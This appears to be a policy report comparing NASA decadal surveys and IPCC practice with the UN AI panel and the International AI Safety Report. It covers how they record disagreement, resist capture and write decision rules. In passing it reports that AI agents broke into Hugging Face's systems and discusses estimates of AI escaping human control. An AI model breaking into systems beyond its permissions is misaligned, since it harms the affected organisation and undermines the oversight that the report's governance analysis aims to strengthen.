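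IPCC reports use fixed terms for uncertainty so that readers don't have to guess what words like "likely" mean. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. The likelihood terms measure only probability, not severity, so a 1 percent chance of a wet summer gets the same label as a 1 percent chance of a flooded city.

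Critics argue that seeking consensus makes the IPCC understate extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. Dang writes that the scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add, so they left out the contested part. The summary disclosed the omission, but people who remembered only the numbers would have missed it. Dang adds that outsiders can't tell how many of the scientists expected a much worse outcome.

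The IPCC handled the same problem better in 2021. Its summary gave a likely range for sea-level rise, then added that a rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It labeled this as low confidence because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Governments approved the summary line by line, including that sentence, so an alarming possibility outside the main estimate can survive even this procedure if the authors state it separately.

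Experts with no record of success may also play down their disputes to keep the public's confidence, the philosopher John Beatty suggests in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*. This may apply to AI assessors, who have hardly any record yet. They may also worry that open disagreement would lose them support. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public backing for environmental policy.

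### How the AI assessments word disagreement

According to its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The report carries a disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel could thus publish within months without having all 40 members negotiate every sentence. But the disclaimer applies equally to every claim, from the number of chatbot users to the chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't show readers which ones are disputed.

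The panel usefully lists areas where it lacks evidence, but missing evidence is different from a dispute in which people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Readers also tend to overlook disclaimers. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the members for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on core issues in a very short time.

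The International AI Safety Report at first recorded disagreement more openly. Its interim edition, from May 2024, included three views on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The first full edition, from January 2025, described the split in much the same way. This wording kept minority views in the text but didn't show how many experts held each view, so readers couldn't tell which views were in the minority.

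In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Almost any expert could agree with that, since it covers nearly every possibility and gives no odds. The edition also draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. But its disclaimer says that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both advisers, and the disclaimer doesn't show which passages either of them would dispute.

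### Better ways to publish a dispute

Signed dissents are the easiest addition. One US commission's *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* required each dissent to give the author's name and affiliation, object to a specific recommendation, and run no longer than one page, even if several members signed it. These limits would keep a determined minority from taking over an assessment. But dissenters have to identify themselves, and a UN panel member could face serious consequences if their government or employer dislikes the dissent.

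Anonymous estimates avoid this problem. Each member would give a probability for a precisely worded event, and the assessment would publish all the answers, not just the average. The MIT Delphi study has shown that hundreds of AI experts will answer such questions. However, two members may give the same figure for opposite reasons, and the figures alone would not show this.

Assessors would record the reasons for a disagreement by stating the disputed question, the main positions, the evidence for each, and what finding would change people's minds. The astronomers' space panel did most of this when it set out three ways to study distant planets and proposed a date for choosing. The UN panel could have done it in its September brief on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel emphasized how the agents behaved, while its critics saw mainly a failure of corporate oversight. A page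 on what evidence would distinguish the two explanations would have been more useful than the panel's view alone.

### Would an unlikely catastrophe stay in the report?

Suppose that a panel of 20 has to assess the chance that an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe within five years. Seventeen members put it at 0.1 percent and three at 20 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1 percent. The average is about 3.1 percent, or 31 times as high:

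(17 × 0.1 + 3 × 20) ÷ 20 = 3.085

Three people's estimates account for nearly all of the average. They may be wrong, but a government that sees only the majority's figure won't know to check.

| Procedure | What a reader would probably learn in this example |
|---|---|
| Single consensus text, as in a decadal survey | The risk is remote, or nothing at all |
| Separate panel report | The three members' reasons, if they sit on the relevant panel |
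| Right to sign a dissent | Their names and reasons, if they choose to use it |
| IPCC summary | The outcome can't be ruled out (low confidence), if governments accept the sentence |
| UN panel's broad consensus | AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", with no odds |
| Safety Report's wording in 2024 | Some experts think it likely and others implausible |
| Published estimates | Seventeen answers of 0.1 percent and three of 20 percent |
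| Named point of dispute | Why the two groups differ and what evidence could settle it |

Most of these procedures preserve the claim in some form, but often without the information anyone would need to act on it. Published estimates show how large the minority is and how worried it is. If the assessment collects them every time, recording disagreement doesn't depend on anyone's courage or the majority's generosity. A rule could then require a written explanation whenever answers differ by, say, a factor of 100, as they do here. That would limit the explanations to the disputes that matter most.

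A minority's estimate can be wrong even if it is published. If one of the three worried members raised their estimate from 20 to 80 percent, the average would almost double to 6.1 percent, even though nothing in the world had changed. This is a reason to print the individual answers and not to treat their average as a finding. The answers also depend on who is on the panel, since a different group of 20 might have had no worried members, or 15.

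## Protection against capture by sponsors, industry and the field itself

The people who choose a panel's members, pay for its work and write its instructions all influence what it concludes. Capture occurs when such influence bends an assessment towards the interests of those who fund it, supply its evidence or sit on it. Decadal surveys look very vulnerable to capture because NASA pays for advice about its own missions, and many of the scientists who give that advice work for universities and laboratories that hope to take part in those missions.

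### What sponsors can do before a survey starts

Sponsors have their best chance to steer a survey before the committee exists, when they negotiate the statement of task. According to the National Academies' 2015 review, one of the Academies' standing committees first holds a meeting where agency officials and scientists discuss what the survey should cover and what it should assume. The sponsors then draft the text and exchange versions with the Academies until everyone accepts it, which can take a year. The White House's budget and science offices have sometimes taken part. The survey's chair has no say in the first version, because the Academies can't appoint a chair until the survey formally begins.

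The committee must then keep to its assigned task, since outside reviewers check that its report covers the whole task and goes no further. "Everybody will get what they asked for, like it or not," the space scientist Charles Kennel said at a 2012 workshop on the surveys.

The wording of a survey's statement of task can decide what happens to a mission. Under the statement for the 2010 astronomy survey, the committee was not to assume that unbuilt projects from earlier surveys would go ahead, so the Space Interferometry Mission, which two surveys had endorsed, had to compete again. But the committee was also not to "uncritically accept" cost estimates from a project's supporters or from the agencies, so the sponsors had agreed to let outsiders check their own figures.

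Sponsors can also change the task once a survey is under way. The instructions for the 2013 solar and space physics survey initially excluded any review of Solar Probe Plus, a spacecraft NASA was developing to fly very close to the Sun. Midway through, NASA asked the committee to examine whether the mission still served the scientific goals that the 2003 survey had set for an earlier version, Solar Probe. Members of several panels formed an extra group to answer NASA's questions, and the change affected the survey's budget and schedule.

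NASA disrupted the work by adding a question midway, but this is weak evidence of capture, because the agency was asking for more scrutiny of a mission it had already chosen and a critical answer would have embarrassed it. Still, a sponsor that can add a question midway could use the same power to remove an awkward one.

Under its statement of task, the 2015 review committee was to examine how two sets of rules affected the surveys, the Academies' own on confidential deliberation and the White House's on unreleased budget plans, "while not offering any recommendations to change them". The committee could describe the problems of the blackout period but could not propose ending it. It is not clear who wanted this limit. The Academies had as much reason to want it as NASA did, since one set of rules was theirs.

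Surveys print their statements of task, so readers can at least see such limits, though not which questions an agency removed during the negotiation.

### Members whose employers could gain

The main legal safeguard is section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that governs committees advising federal agencies. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the Act also applied to a committee of the National Academies. Congress responded the same year by exempting the Academies from most of the Act and adding section 15 to govern them instead.

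Section 15 bars an agency from using advice it has commissioned from an Academies committee unless the committee was free of the government's management and control. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint and give the public a reasonable opportunity to comment, before the appointments if practicable. They must make their best efforts to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. If they decide that a conflict is unavoidable, they can appoint the person but must disclose the conflict promptly and publicly. The membership must be "fairly balanced", and the final report must reflect the Academies' independent judgment.

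This is a clever design, because a sponsor that took control of a committee would lose the right to rely on the report it had paid for. Its weakness is that the Academies themselves decide whether a committee is balanced and whether a conflict is unavoidable. Public comment is a limited check on those decisions because nominees disclose their interests confidentially, so anyone who wants to object has only a short biography and whatever else is publicly known.

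The Academies also distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. A conflict involves a current interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. The interest counts as a conflict if it could significantly impair the member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A scientist who has argued for 20 years that NASA should explore Europa has a point of view, and the remedy is to also appoint people who favor other destinations.

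The distinction is easier to apply to a drug company's shareholder than to a planetary scientist. A professor owns no part of a Mars rover, but the professor's laboratory may build an instrument for it, and students there may depend on grants to analyze its data. If the Academies treated every such link as a conflict, very few people qualified to judge a mission would be left. So the surveys in effect rely on members having different interests rather than none, on the theory that a Mars specialist will notice when a colleague oversells Europa.

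### Interests that a whole field shares

Balancing the interests on a committee can protect one part of a field against another, but not the public against an interest that all its members share. Planetary scientists disagree about where to send the next spacecraft, but hardly any of them want a smaller budget for planetary science.

There is some evidence that this shared interest affects the surveys. The National Academies acknowledge that, with few exceptions, survey programs have been too ambitious to complete or even start within the decade. One reason they give is that committees have been reluctant to plan for a worst-case budget "for fear they will be given it". This is a sensible negotiating tactic, but it makes the field's advice about what the country can afford partly a bid for more money. The 2011 planetary survey's request for larger research grants may well have been justified,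 but nobody on the committee had much reason to argue against it.

Checks on the size of the program a field proposes have to come from outside the field. A statement of task can require a committee to stay within expected budgets, and an independent contractor estimates what the missions will cost. Sponsors are therefore also a safeguard, because if the Academies removed them from the process entirely, nobody left would have a strong reason to ask whether the program was too big.

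An assessment of AI risk could have a similar problem. People who study the dangers of AI tend to get more funding and attention when governments believe the dangers are serious, and people who build AI products tend to gain when governments believe they are not. If only one of these groups wrote the assessment, its members would share a bias that they could not correct by debating each other.

### How far to trust the favorable record

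The 2015 review is the main source for the view that the surveys resist capture. It found no widespread dissatisfaction and reported that nobody had suggested a survey's outcome was "tied to the composition of the relevant survey committee". A critic worried about capture would suggest exactly that, so the strength of this evidence depends on who asked the questions and who answered them.

NASA alone paid for the review, and its committee included Roger Blandford and Daniel Baker, who had chaired surveys it covered. Under a conflict-of-interest policy the Academies adopted in 2003, people should not serve on a committee whose central purpose is to evaluate their own work. The committee concluded that the surveys had been "very successful", although the Academies could reply that its central purpose was to find lessons, not to evaluate anyone's work.

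The report's front matter shows that the outside review was not very independent either. Four of the 12 reviewers were members of the Space Studies Board, which runs the National Academies' space science surveys, and one of those four worked at a NASA center. Christopher McKee, one of the two people who made sure that the committee considered the reviewers' comments, had co-chaired the 2001 astronomy survey.

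The review still has value. The committee rejected NASA's proposal to rank scientific goals separately, which it probably wouldn't have done if the agency controlled it. But the review can't establish that the field as a whole judges itself fairly, because nearly everyone who took part belonged to the field or worked with it.

A stronger test would compare each survey's ranking with the employers and past projects of its committee and panel members. If missions ranked higher when more of their supporters were members, that would suggest capture, although the best missions might also attract the best-known scientists. The names and affiliations are public, so anyone could do this without the Academies' permission.

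### When the sponsor turns hostile

The rules in section 15 protect individual committees, but not the Academies themselves if the government stops commissioning work from them, which has recently become a serious possibility.

Spending at the National Academies' operating arm fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, August 2026). Spending on direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 percent. Spending from NASA funds fell by 20 percent and from NSF funds by 27 percent, while spending from Department of Energy funds rose by 10 percent. The Academies caution that a year's spending partly reflects awards from earlier years, so these figures don't directly measure how much the government canceled. But the Academies lost more than 50 federal contracts, cut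 their staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five program divisions into two centers.

The Academies had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, according to Wadman (2025) in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*. Mervis (2025), in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm*, reported that the reorganization could eliminate up to a fifth of the Academies' advisory boards. This could matter for the surveys because standing bodies at the Academies are supposed to watch over a survey's program after its committee disbands.

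Politicians have also attacked the Academies' impartiality. In April 2026, Republicans on the House science committee questioned their "opaque funding" and "potentially compromised objectivity", particularly on greenhouse gases (AIP, *The Week of April 20, 2026*, 2026). President Trump and other Republicans have since proposed ending all federal funding for the Academies, and they allege conflicts of interest on some climate panels. The Academies responded by hiring a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator.

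Nothing in these accounts suggests that a committee changed a finding to please the government. In September 2025, while the administration was trying to withdraw the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, the Academies used their own money for a report that found the evidence of harm from those gases to be beyond scientific dispute. But Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the Academies' current studies, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid antagonizing the administration. Schekman thinks it didn't work. If such caution affects which studies the Academies propose, readers won't know, because there is no record of the studies that nobody proposed.

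The Academies are still better protected than committees inside the government. *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has dismissed hundreds of experts from federal advisory boards since January 2025. A president can't dismiss a member of a survey committee, but an agency can decline to pay for the next survey. An assessment that has to last therefore needs several sponsors or some independent funding.

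### Who pays for the AI assessments and runs them

The British government is the closest thing the International AI Safety Report has to a lead sponsor. It led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the project, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and its AI Security Institute provides most of the secretariat. The report's writers have final say over the text, but the institute's staff depend on one government for their jobs, and a British minister could presumably end the arrangement.

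Other governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, and some of their nominees have had reason to favor the AI industry because their jobs included helping domestic companies grow. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, an early list, includes a French member who coordinated national AI policy from the government's directorate for enterprises and an Israeli member who headed a national plan for AI infrastructure. This is a reason to let such officials comment on a draft but not approve it, which is how the Safety Report works.

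The UN panel has more sponsors but little secure funding. In a draft of the panel's terms, the United Nations (2025) proposed to run the secretariat "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, provided the contributions were public. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks four donors for making its work possible: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by the founder of eBay. The list doesn't show how much each donor gave, or whether it gave money or help in kind.

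None of the donors is an obvious threat to the panel's independence. Three governments and a foundation are harder to please all at once than a single sponsor, and none of the donors is a frontier AI company. But the panel has to keep asking for money, and two members of its secretariat work on fundraising and logistics. Spain, one of the donors, also co-led the negotiations on the panel's founding resolution and offered to host its first in-person meeting. It helped write the panel's instructions and then helped pay for the panel, much as NASA does with a survey.

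UN staff do much of the supporting work for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretariat's coordinator is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's under-secretary-general for digital technologies, and nine rapporteurs come from UN agencies and departments that deal with subjects such as telecommunications, culture and human rights. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover the rapporteurs, who could also influence a text if they summarize the members' discussions. In its *FAQ*, the panel states that the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work and that its findings don't need the UN's approval.

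Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find these assurances insufficient. They want the panel to publish the size and conditions of each donation, and donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the panel has its own policies to promote. They stress that they have no evidence of capture.

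Their article shows how hard it is to find critics without connections. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, but the panel has not made similar disclosures about its own members.

### The vote in the General Assembly

Member states adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", arguing that authoritarian governments might influence them. The delegate also objected to what the administration called a nontransparent selection process.

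The fear of authoritarian control looks exaggerated, because the panel has two members from China and one from Russia, and it has no power to regulate. The objection to the selection process is more reasonable. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described the review of the candidates as independent, but three UN bodies carried it out: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Staff from all three now serve in the panel's secretariat.

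Ukraine, like the United States, had doubts about the membership. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine raised a concern about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. A public comment period like the one in section 15 would have let governments and outside scientists raise such concerns about candidates before the Secretary-General settled on a list.

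Because the United States voted against the panel, its government is also unlikely to help the panel obtain evidence from American companies, which include many of the leading developers.

### Company employees on the panel

Six members of the UN panel work for companies that develop AI. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several other members have founded or run smaller firms. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

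Six industry employees on a panel of 40 can't control its report, and they know things about commercial AI that professors may not. But their employers have a direct financial interest in what the panel writes about frontier models, so the National Academies would probably treat several of them as having a conflict. It could appoint them only by publicly declaring the conflict unavoidable. The Safety Report lets frontier companies comment on drafts but not write them, which is safer but gives up some inside knowledge.

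The UN panel relies mainly on disclosure. An early draft of its terms (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but members must now disclose financial, professional and personal interests. They have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. However, Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report contains no declarations by individual members. A reader can see that Nickel works for Meta but not whether any of the professors consults for an AI company or owns shares in one.

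The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favor the most open of these approaches, together with a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on when a member has to step aside. They are right that disclosure alone achieves little. A member who works for Google DeepMind could declare that interest and still help write the passage on Google's safety testing. Readers would know about the possible bias, but the declaration would not prevent it.

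Some interests would not appear on a financial disclosure form. Tucker and colleagues argue that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of the panel's best-known members, and that the everyday harms of existing systems get less attention. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Concern about these risks is a point of view rather than a conflict of interest, and many people would share it for good reasons. The decadal survey approach would be to keep Bengio and give people with other priorities equal influence. The panel includes a specialist in children's rights and a philosopher of technology, among others, but it has not published an account of how it chose its topics, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence those members had.

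### Developers control the evidence

Even a panel with perfect membership rules would depend on AI companies for much of what it knows. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticizes developers for testing their own models but bases many of its own statements about what AI can do on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

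NASA knows its own budget plans and spacecraft better than a survey committee does, but it is a public agency that asked for the survey. An AI company may have good commercial and security reasons to keep its models and test results secret, as well as bad reasons. It also employs many of the people who understand those models best and can fire them.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how this can affect outside evaluators. After the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni,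 who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not publicly specified what information it says they mishandled.

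The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

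Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company that lets in an investigator still needs rules about what its staff may pass on, particularly about a security breach, and people can break such rules with the best intentions. A company can also enforce a vague rule against people who have become inconvenient.

The case matters to a standing assessment whichever account is correct. OpenAI had invited METR in, and at least one of the researchers thought talking to METR was part of his job, but the company and the researchers now disagree about what he was allowed to do. Employees at any developer who read about this may decide to say less to the next evaluator, or to have a lawyer approve every answer. Either would give the evaluator a more favorable picture of the developer, even if no one lied.

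### Which safeguards an AI assessment could copy

Much of the surveys' protection against capture comes from procedures that an AI assessment or its sponsors could adopt on their own. The surveys offer no model for the rest of what an AI assessment needs, because a survey committee rarely has to get evidence from an organization that would prefer to withhold it.

| Safeguard | Who could introduce it | Does it need a new law? |
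|---|---|---|
| Public comment on named candidates | The UN Secretary-General, before the next appointments | No |
| Published declarations of members' interests | The UN panel and the Safety Report's chair | No |
| Members step aside when the text concerns their employer | The same | No |
| Published amounts and conditions for each donation | The secretariats and the donors | No |
| Written terms for contact between a developer's staff and evaluators | Developers and evaluators, by contract | No, but a developer could refuse |
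| Access to models, internal test results and incident records | Governments with authority over developers | Yes, if access is to be a right |
| Protection for employees who give evidence to an assessment | The same | In most cases |

Public comment would be the easiest to add. The current members of the UN panel serve until February 2029, which leaves plenty of time to arrange a comment period for their successors. Some governments would probably use it to attack candidates for political reasons, but the Secretary-General could read the comments without having to act on them, just as Section 15 leaves the decision with the Academies.

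Section 15 also makes independence a condition for using the advice. A group of governments could copy this by agreeing to cite an assessment in their regulations only if its panel had published its members' interests and no sponsor had controlled the text. Panels that wanted influence would then have a reason to follow the rules. This seems likely to work better than a general promise of independence, which is easy to make.

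Written terms for contact with evaluators would prevent some disputes like the one at OpenAI. A developer and an evaluator could agree which employees may talk to the evaluator, which subjects need clearance, and how quickly the developer has to grant or refuse it. The developer would also promise not to punish anyone who kept to the agreement. But it could end the contract at any time, or choose an evaluator that asks for less, so the arrangement would be least reliable when the evidence was most damaging.

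Only a government can remove that option, and the General Assembly can't, because its resolutions don't bind companies. A national law could require developers to give a named body access to their models, their unpublished test results and the employees who ran the tests. The law could also forbid developers to fire anyone for answering the body's questions truthfully. The body could then check developers' claims and pass its conclusions to an international assessment without revealing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

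This would reduce the companies' control over the evidence but give more to the governments that pass such laws. A panel that got its evidence through an American or British agency would see only what that agency chose to share, and the agency might want to protect a domestic company or hide a capability that its military found useful. The panel would need access through at least two governments with different interests, for the same reason that a survey committee needs both Mars and Europa scientists.

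## Decision rules for conditions that change after publication

A survey committee disbands when its report comes out, but NASA works from the ranking for about ten years. During that time budgets shrink, missions get more expensive and rockets fail. A committee can't foresee most of these events, but it can say in advance what should change if particular ones happen. Sponsors first formally asked for such decision rules in the statement of task for the 2010 astronomy survey.

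### The parts of a rule

A complete decision rule has a trigger that outsiders can observe, a threshold, a prescribed change, and somebody who decides whether the trigger has occurred. Committees often leave out the last part because they assume everyone will recognize the event.

The 2010 astronomy survey, for example, made its second-ranked medium space mission depend on whether astronomers detected a faint pattern in the oldest light in the universe, which would be evidence that the universe expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found the pattern. Less than a year later, a joint analysis with the team behind Europe's Planck satellite showed that dust in our own galaxy could explain the signal. An agency that acted on the first announcement would have been responding to a false alarm, so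 a rule that depends on a discovery should also specify how strong the evidence must be.

In their 2015 review, the National Academies advise committees to write plain if-then rules and collect them in one place. They warn against vague terms such as "balance", which nobody can check. They also advise leaving responses to disasters, such as the loss of a spacecraft, to the agency.

| Survey | Trigger and threshold | Prescribed change | Who decides |
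|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, 2011 | Independent estimate for the Mars rover above about $2.5 billion | Defer or cancel the rover | An independent evaluator |
| Planetary, 2011 | Budget below the projection, by no stated amount | Scale back or delay large missions first | NASA, by implication |
| Earth science, 2007 | A mission's cost grows by about 10 percent | Delay later missions | NASA, by implication |
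| Planetary, 2022 | Mars Sample Return at least 20 percent over $5.3 billion, or above about 35 percent of the division's budget in any year | Seek more money | NASA, by implication |

### The rules of the 2011 planetary survey

The National Research Council ranked a Mars rover first, and an independent estimate put its cost at $3.5 billion. The council recommended that NASA fly the rover only if a second evaluation, of a more settled design, confirmed a cost of no more than about $2.5 billion. Otherwise, NASA should defer or cancel the rover, along with the later missions that would bring its samples to Earth. The council offered no cheaper Mars mission as a substitute.

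The committee chose $2.5 billion for two reasons. It was the most members were willing to spend on the rover without giving Mars too much of the decade's program. It was also slightly more than the contractor's estimate for flying the existing design without its European rover, which indicated that engineers could meet the threshold.

Another rule depended on the Curiosity rover, which was due to land on Mars in 2012 using the same landing system as the new rover. If the landing failed and engineers couldn't fix the problem in time for a 2018 launch, the new rover would lose its place. The landing was close to an ideal trigger because its date was known and nobody could dispute the result. Curiosity landed safely, so the rule was never triggered.

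The committee's rule for the second-ranked mission, a Europa orbiter, was looser and set no price. Under it, NASA should fly the orbiter only if engineers made it cheaper and the planetary budget grew, so that it didn't displace any other recommended mission.

If the whole budget fell short, NASA should first scale back or delay large missions. It should change the medium (New Frontiers) and small (Discovery) missions only if that wasn't enough. It should also give high priority to protecting research grants and technology development.

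### What happened when the budget fell

When the survey came out, the cut to the planetary division's budget was only a forecast. SpaceNews reported that the White House's new plan showed planetary spending declining from $1.54 billion to $1.25 billion by 2016. The actual budget was still $1.44 billion in 2012, fell to $1.22 billion in 2013, and was back at $1.45 billion by 2015. The National Academies concluded in 2015 that the decision rules had worked despite the cut, but described the budget as falling from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion just as the survey came out.

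The committee finished its report before it could see the new plan. Nine days after the release, the division's director, Jim Green, told a NASA advisory group that he expected to have about $1 billion for a large mission, not $2.5 billion. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Future of NASA Planetary Flagship Missions in Doubt* (2011), Green praised the committee for giving NASA clear rules for such a situation.

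At first NASA followed the decision rules. In April 2011 it agreed with the European Space Agency (ESA) to replace their two planned Mars rovers with one. That July, House appropriators endorsed the rules and set aside $4 million to study cheaper versions of the top two missions, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Exploring Mars and Beyond* (2011). In September NASA told ESA that it could no longer afford the rocket for a joint Mars orbiter, and ESA asked Russia to join instead. The survey committee had called the partnership with ESA crucial, but its rules for budget cuts did nothing to protect it.

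SpaceRef reported that the Obama administration had cut large missions first, as the committee had advised. The National Academies' midterm assessment, *Visions into Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2018), found nearly the opposite. NASA had made both large missions cheaper, but the survey had required that even without budget cuts. In response to the cuts, NASA delayed small and medium missions and left the large ones alone. It invited proposals for Discovery missions in 2010 and 2014 and planned the next call for 2019, although the survey had recommended one at least every two years.

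Both accounts can be right about different years, but the later record suggests that the rule did little to constrain NASA once it wanted to start two large missions. The rule also had a design flaw that the committee hadn't mentioned. Delaying a large mission saves much money only before detailed planning begins, because spending rises steeply after that.

The rule for budget cuts also set no minimum size or duration for the shortfall. By 2018 the division expected $17.1 billion for the whole decade, only 3 percent less than the $17.6 billion the committee had assumed. Postponing a Europa mission for years because of a temporary dip could have been an overreaction. With a threshold such as "10 percent below the projection for two years in a row," NASA would have known what kind of shortfall the committee meant.

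The National Academies found that planetary research grants grew under the rules, from $162.5 million in 2011 to $222.6 million in 2016. Cartier found roughly flat spending across NASA's science programs, but the two findings cover different fields and periods. The planetary figures also come from a keyword search of contracts, because NASA didn't track the money in the survey's categories.

The rover rule worked best. When NASA proposed a Mars rover for 2020, Squyres, the survey's former chair, called the plan broadly consistent with the rules in *Programmatic Balance in the Decadal Survey* if the rover collected samples that a later mission could bring back, and "completely inconsistent" if it didn't. NASA built a rover that collects samples, and in 2018 its budget was about $2.5 billion. NASA might have made the same choices without the rule, but the committee had given it a specific price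 and purpose to meet.

### Planning for rising, flat and falling budgets

The 2011 committee published two complete programs. One fitted the budget NASA expected, and the other added a cheaper Europa orbiter in case the budget grew. If money still remained, the committee recommended that NASA first spend more on small missions, then add a medium one, and only then start another large one. Together with the instructions for cuts, these plans covered four levels of funding. By the time the report came out, even the smaller program assumed too large a budget.

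The solar physicists, who reported later, wrote three rules for successive cuts. NASA should first shrink or delay its larger missions, then give up the planned increase in small ones, and finally delay new research funding. By fiscal year 2015 NASA was already applying the third rule, and the committee had not written a rule for further cuts.

To make the starting point more reliable, the National Academies suggest averaging a division's recent budgets, adjusting the average for inflation, and planning for a better and a worse case around it. A committee could do this even during the blackout period. But this method wouldn't have predicted the swings of the 2010s. By 2018 the planetary budget had reached $2.2 billion, 54 percent more than in 2011.

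When the National Academies reviewed the decision rules in 2015, agencies had used only those for worsening conditions. Rules for improving conditions matter too, because extra money attracts projects that nobody has ranked. As planetary budgets recovered, NASA was studying a Europa lander that the 2011 committee had not prioritized, while small missions, which were supposed to get extra money first, were still behind schedule.

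### Mars Sample Return

Perseverance, the rover NASA built under the 2011 rules, landed in February 2021 and began collecting rock samples. The 2022 planetary survey made bringing those samples to Earth NASA's highest scientific priority in robotic exploration and assumed a cost of $5.3 billion. At the survey's release, its co-chair Philip Christensen said NASA should finish the project "with no changes in its current design", according to Foust's *The future of Mars science missions*.

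AIP reported that an independent board had already rejected NASA's tentative $3 billion estimate and recommended assuming $4.4 billion for development, excluding launch and operations. NASA and Congress then raised the project's annual budget from $242 million in 2021 to $822 million in 2023.

The survey committee wrote a decision rule to stop the project from crowding out other planetary missions. As Dreier (2023) quotes it, the rule applied if the cost rose at least 20 percent above $5.3 billion, to about $6.4 billion or more, or if the project took more than about 35 percent of the division's budget in any year. NASA was then to work with the administration and Congress to get more money for the project.

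The rule had precise thresholds but a weak remedy. The committee could advise NASA to ask for money, but it couldn't make Congress agree, and it didn't say what NASA should do if Congress refused. The 2011 committee had told NASA to defer or cancel the rover in that case.

Undark (2024) reported that in September 2023 a new independent board estimated the mission might cost between $8 billion and $11 billion. That was 51 to 108 percent above the survey's figure, so even the low estimate was far over the threshold.

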